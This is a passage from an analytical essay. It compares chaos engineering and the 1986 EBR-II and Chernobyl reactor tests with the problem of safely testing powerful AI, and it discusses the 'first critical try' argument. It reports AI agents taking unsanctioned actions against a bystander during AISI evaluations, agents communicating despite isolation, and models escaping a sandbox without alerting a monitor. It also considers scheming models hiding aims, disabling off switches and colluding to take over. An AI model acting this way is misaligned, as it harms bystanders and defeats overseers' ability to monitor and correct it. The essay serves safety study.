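
A chaos engineer chooses the fault, the machines and the share of users affected. ChAP limits its experiments to 5% of a region's traffic and stops harmful ones within minutes. In these AI tests, the agent chose what to do and to whom, so the blast radius was everything it could reach. AISI's agents could reach the public internet, and nothing monitored the evaluation itself while it ran. Staff stopped the problem quickly once they knew about it, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

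Netflix's engineers advise injecting only faults that a system should survive. AISI thought it was following a similar rule, because it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models. It now says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Google had similarly misjudged how far the effects of its database test would spread. AISI had also relied on alignment training, without explicit instructions, to keep its agents away from bystanders.

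The people at risk were different too. When a Netflix experiment goes wrong, it mostly harms Netflix's own customers, and the company can compensate them and repair its own servers. The maintainer had no connection with AISI, and the institute had to ask GitHub, which hosts the project, to help remove what the agents had left behind.

The advice to start small carries over well. A tester can run one agent and read everything it did before running ten. If agents can find one another's messages, running 1,200 at once is riskier than running them separately, and the results are less informative because the runs are not independent.

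AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was able to resume most of the paused tests. Limits on access, like the barriers Xu tested, do not depend on the model's intentions. Monitoring is less certain to work. In an AISI experiment that 凤凰网 describes, a monitor watched models' actions, but not their reasoning, during attempts to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but when it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

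Cutting off internet access weakens the evidence, because it makes the environment easier for a model to recognise as a test. Testers can restore some realism by supplying recorded copies of real websites and allowing only the outside connections that a task needs. They can also search records of models' ordinary work for misbehaviour, which gives them evidence from a real setting without putting bystanders at risk to create it.

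## The argument that the worst AI failure cannot be rehearsed

When Netflix rehearses the loss of a region, its other regions carry the traffic. Nobody could rehearse an AI's seizure of power this way, because if the AI succeeded, people would be unable to fix the problem and try again. In AI safety, the "first critical try" is the first time an AI system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its safety measures failed.

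Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It separates the time before an AI could defeat humanity, when engineers can still correct their mistakes, from the time after. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the idea apart to see which pieces hold. Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

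1. At some point somebody will build an AI that could kill or permanently disempower humanity if it tried.
2. Nobody can safely test this AI by giving it a real chance to do so, because a bad result would be final.
3. Developers must therefore judge it from weaker AIs, or from its own behaviour in conditions where it could not succeed.
4. Those tests differ from the real situation in ways that could change what the AI does.
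5. The first real test of the safety measures will therefore also be the first chance to lose everything.

The conclusion is about what happens if the measures fail, not how likely they are to fail. Carlsmith compares the situation to taking a sip from a new bottle of water. The drinker has only one chance to find out whether the water contains a deadly poison, but has excellent reason to think it doesn't. People have succeeded at very difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The argument is alarming only if safe tests of AI are not similar enough to real use, so it depends mostly on premise 4.

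### What a weaker AI cannot show

*AGI Ruin* argues that because a more capable AI has more options, it may have problems that never appeared in weaker ones, and problems that developers thought they had fixed may return. Some temptations may not exist until the AI can see a way to win. Yudkowsky's later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), uses a loan as an analogy for testing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Lending somebody ten dollars does not show whether they would be honest with a billion, because a thief waiting for a larger sum would also return the ten.

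The problem of AIs deliberately looking well behaved to deceive their developers should appear fairly late. Lacking better information, *AGI Ruin* guesses that it will appear about halfway through the sequence of problems, which would mean that roughly half of them first appear after AIs can hide them.

Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, as they do with model organisms. *AGI Ruin* accepts that this would help if the researchers foresaw every dangerous problem, reproduced each one in the right form, and found solutions that still worked on stronger AIs. If there were five late problems, and researchers had an independent 90% chance of managing all three steps for each, their chance of dealing with all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how good work on each problem could still leave a large overall risk.

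Tests can also miss a problem even when no deception is involved. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer spacecraft after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best explanation, as Yudkowsky recounts, is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes for 11 months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well, but no test on the ground could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Facebook's short drills had a similar limitation, because the backlog of data to copy grew with the length of an outage.

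Yudkowsky picked a spacecraft that failed, and concedes that space probes succeed more often than not. The example shows that a first attempt can go wrong despite expert preparation, but not that it usually does.

### Four conditions for breaking something safely

Engineers can cause faults in live software because spare capacity keeps working, someone can stop the experiment, the harm is limited, and the fault does not react to the test. Each of these conditions is doubtful for a highly capable AI.

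Facebook could drain one data centre because the others were healthy, but in its 2021 outage nothing healthy remained to take over. An AI company can keep an older model in reserve, which is enough if the new one only stops working. If an AI were trying to take control, the spare capacity would have to be people, institutions and computers beyond its reach. Premise 1 describes an AI against which these would not be enough.

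ChAP usually stops a harmful experiment within minutes, and the servers do nothing to prevent this. An AI with bad aims would have a reason to disable its off switch, or to behave well until switching it off no longer helped. Operators can also lose the ability to correct a system that isn't resisting them. In November 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect the battery. According to Yudkowsky, the update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates and NASA never regained contact. Google's engineers had a milder version of this problem when they could not reverse their database test, but they had a second method to fall back on.

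A tester can limit the harm by confining the AI, for example by cutting off the internet and supplying only fake bank accounts. But the test is meant to show what the AI does when it has a real opportunity to cause harm, and confinement removes that opportunity. Chaos engineers face the same trade-off when they limit an experiment to a few users, but they can usually raise the share in stages, and if they go too far, they can repair the resulting outage. With an AI of the kind in premise 1, going one stage too far could be final. *AGI Ruin* goes further and argues that an AI much smarter than people would probably be dangerous even if people only read what it wrote, because it could manipulate them. If that is right, no useful test of such an AI has a limited blast radius. Nobody has shown that the argument is right, and it concerns AIs much more capable than current ones.

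A slow server stays slow whether or not anyone is watching, while current models often suspect a test. Some arithmetic shows how badly this can damage the evidence. Suppose developers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly waiting for an opportunity to take power. They then run 300 tests and see no misbehaviour. If a model with such a plan would give itself away in one test out of a hundred, its chance of getting through all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then puts the chance that the model has such a plan at:

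(0.10 × 0.049) / (0.10 × 0.049 + 0.90) ≈ 0.5%

If a model with such a plan would never give itself away, its chance of passing every test rises from 4.9% to 100%. The probability that the model has such a plan then stays at 10%, the developers' starting estimate, and another million clean tests would not change it. Testing can therefore be very informative or worthless, depending on how often a scheming model would slip, and developers do not know that rate for a model more capable than any they have studied.

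### Failures that come early

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment, the problem of giving an AI acceptable aims. Yudkowsky says that conclusion misrepresents his view, and *AGI Ruin* does say that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Their disagreement is over whether that information will be enough.

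Christiano has good reasons to expect a lot of rehearsal. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training works against any AI that conceals its abilities. So before an AI can build a terrible weapon, another should visibly do something slightly less impressive. Researchers can also study deception in AIs that are still bad at it. The other problems hardly matter if researchers fail to solve deception, but once they solve it, AIs will no longer hide the problems that remain, and researchers can work on those in the ordinary way. This is a strong answer to the guess that half the problems come after deception, although it requires a solution to deception that keeps working as AIs improve.

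Carlsmith adds that people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from that. An AI's first attempt would also be untested, and one reader of Yudkowsky's essay asks whether the difficulty of succeeding on the first try should make that attempt likely to fail. Another reader replies that each side in a war gets only one try and one still wins, so a side only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. This second reader also doubts that defeating one attempt would reliably prevent the next.

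The incidents of July 2026 support Christiano up to a point, because people could still stop the models and study what had gone wrong. But an early failure is most useful when engineers can check that they have fixed it, and nobody could tell how much of the later models' better behaviour came from suspecting that they were being tested.

Christiano also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". Chaos Monkey forced Netflix's programmers to fix their services, but an AI that sells well while hiding bad aims puts no such pressure on anybody.

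### The time between one model and the next

Christiano expects AI capability to rise gradually, without a single leap from safe AIs to dangerous ones, so developers can keep training and checking along the way. Chaos engineers similarly widen an experiment in stages.

Yudkowsky replies that gradual change helps only people who have time to respond to it. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest one unit after another, but France could not rebuild its border fortifications before the next unit arrived. Readers of the essay dispute some of its military history, but their objections do not affect this point. For AI, gradual change helps only if the time between models is long enough to test a model, find the cause of any problem and correct it.

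The first of these is probably shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

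Suppose a certain gain in capability used to take 12 months, and testing a model and correcting its problems takes 4 months. If progress becomes s times as fast, developers have 12/s − 4 months to spare.

| Pace compared with before | Months between models | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The figures of 12 and four are invented. With these numbers, doubling the pace halves the interval between models but removes three-quarters of the spare time. At the top of METR's range, any delay would push testing past the arrival of the next model.

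Christiano expects AI to speed up safety research too. If testing and correction also went twice as fast, they would take two months and leave four to spare. But some of that work is hard to speed up, such as waiting to see whether a correction lasts. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and there is no such answer to check against when judging whether a model's aims are acceptable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is a reason to doubt both that AI research is about to accelerate out of control on its own and that AI will speed up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else.

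The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought for experiments. The cause affects whether the pace will keep rising, but it doesn't change how much time the testers have now.

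Carlsmith warns that developers may not recognise the first critical try when it comes. The same difficulty has already arisen with a much less serious threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

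### Defences outside the model

Another reply is to make premise 1 false by making society able to withstand an AI with bad aims. Developers would then not have to judge its aims correctly on the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues call alignment only one of many defences and resilience the most neglected of them. They also expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI progresses. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a fuller case. It likens AI to electricity and the internet and argues that its use in safety-critical fields lags far behind its invention. If so, there will be time to find an AI's faults before it runs anything vital.

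This resembles chaos engineering, and people can rehearse many of these defences. A bank, for example, can practise restoring its records without exposing them to a dangerous AI. Such drills meet the conditions for safe fault injection about as well as Google's do. But they test the defences only against faults that people have thought of, and a more capable attacker might find others.

Carlsmith thinks it is plausible and worthwhile to prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over. Preventing a group from being able to do so is harder. Defending against a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman AI, and monitoring an AI that people cannot follow may require another AI. AIs then gain more and more power, and the attackers and defenders could take over if they joined forces. They might not need to plan it. During a war, for example, many AIs might see the same opportunity at once,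 or some might join in after seeing another act.

Carlsmith suggests denying AIs private channels they could use to coordinate. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in July 2026, but they found a way to communicate. Defenders that are copies of one model could also all fail for the same reason, like data centres on a single backbone.

Yudkowsky replies that a plan in which AIs keep one another in check still has to work the first time. An aeroplane with wings still has weight, and it falls if the wings fail. He is right, but this shows only that a mistake would be serious. To show that a mistake is likely, he needs the separate argument that nobody understands these systems well enough. Two experiments on nuclear reactors illustrate how much such understanding matters.

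### Two reactors in April 1986

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small reactor at Argonne National Laboratory's site in Idaho. On 3 April 1986, with the reactor at full power and its automatic shutdown disabled, engineers switched off the main pumps that cooled the core. The temperature rose quickly, but then the power fell by itself and was close to zero within about five minutes. The reactor suffered no damage. Later that day the engineers returned it to full power and stopped the flow that carried heat to the steam plant, and again it shut itself down.

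Just over three weeks later, on 26 April, staff at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ran their own safety test to find out whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They too had disabled some of the automatic protection. Less than a minute after the test began, an uncontrolled power surge destroyed the reactor.

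In both cases, people deliberately interfered with a reactor's cooling after switching off some of its safeguards. The results differed mainly because the two reactors responded to heat in opposite ways. When EBR-II grew hotter, its metal fuel and the structures around it expanded. More neutrons then escaped from the core instead of splitting atoms, so the chain reaction slowed. The core also sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. The sodium was far below its boiling point and kept circulating and removing heat without the pumps.

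Chernobyl's reactor used water for cooling and graphite to sustain the reaction. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up and boiled more of it. Pressing the emergency button should have stopped this by lowering the control rods. But the rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons, and as they started to move, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the shutdown system increased the reaction there for the first few seconds.

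Suppose a 1% rise in power causes, through heating, a further change of f%, which causes another of f²%, and so on. If f is between −1 and 1, the total change is 1 / (1 − f) percent, so the original 1% shrinks to about 0.67% when f is −0.5 and grows to 2% when f is 0.5. If f is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and only something outside the loop can stop the rise.

EBR-II's engineers knew that heat would slow their reactor. They had run it for about two decades, calculated what should happen, and spent two years working up through milder tests. The milder tests were informative because the same expansion of metal controls the reaction at both low and full power.

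Chernobyl's staff had planned to run their test at a moderate power of at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the reactor's power fell far below that, and they could raise it only to about 200, even after withdrawing nearly all the control rods. This type of reactor was less stable at low power than at full power, so running the test at low power made it more dangerous, though it looked gentler. The staff had treated the exercise as a test of electrical equipment. Soviet specialists had seen the defect in the control rods at another plant in 1983, but they had not corrected it at Chernobyl or made sure the operators there understood it.

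Starting small is therefore safe only if engineers know how the danger changes with scale, and disabling safeguards is safe only if something else will reliably prevent an accident. EBR-II is limited evidence about larger reactors, since Chernobyl's reactor produced about 50 times as much heat.

### Whether AI has anything like EBR-II's physics

The engineers in Idaho caused a fault that could have led to a meltdown, and they did so because they had strong grounds to expect that it would not. Nobody would stage a reactor's worst failure at full scale either, but the engineers still gathered excellent evidence about it. So being unable to rehearse an AI catastrophe does not by itself leave developers without evidence about one. That would happen only if they also lacked a dependable theory connecting the tests they can run to the situation they fear.

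Yudkowsky argues that AI developers lack such a theory. He says careful engineers succeed on a first attempt because they take on only projects that science already strongly implies should work. NASA's methods can usually turn a sound spacecraft design into a working spacecraft, but they could not produce a virus that makes people immortal, because nobody has a sound design for one. Yudkowsky puts safe superintelligence in the same class. EBR-II fits this account well. Its engineers got the dangerous test right because they already had the theory.

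The EBR-II test fits another of Yudkowsky's comparisons less well. *AGI Ruin* likens a powerful AI to a reactor core that stays safe only while people actively maintain certain features of its design. EBR-II stayed safe when its pumps were shut off at full power, so a powerful machine can be safe without constant attention if its designers build the right response into it.

AI has some physical limits that do not depend on a model's aims. A model needs chips and electricity, so cutting the power stops it if it runs only on the machines that lose power. But somebody has to cut the power in time, whereas the EBR-II reactor slowed down on its own. No known process makes an AI's aims milder as its abilities grow, in the way that expanding metal slows a reactor as it heats up.

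AI research also contains a feedback loop of uncertain strength. Better AI helps researchers build still better AI, but each discovery uses up some of the easier ideas and leaves harder ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI's help must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, expects that help to grow and thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding falls far short of a measurement of f, whereas EBR-II's engineers had worked out how their reactor would respond to heat before they turned off the pumps.

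A closer counterpart to their programme would place model organisms with bad aims behind barriers such as restricted permissions and isolated networks. Researchers would raise the models' abilities in small steps, write down before each step how well they expected the barriers to hold, and stop if a result fell outside the prediction. A long series of correct predictions would be much better evidence than a long series of clean tests, because it would show that the researchers understood how the danger changes with capability. However, a barrier could still hold at every level tried and then fail suddenly at the next. Researchers would also have to make new predictions for each new model, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed.
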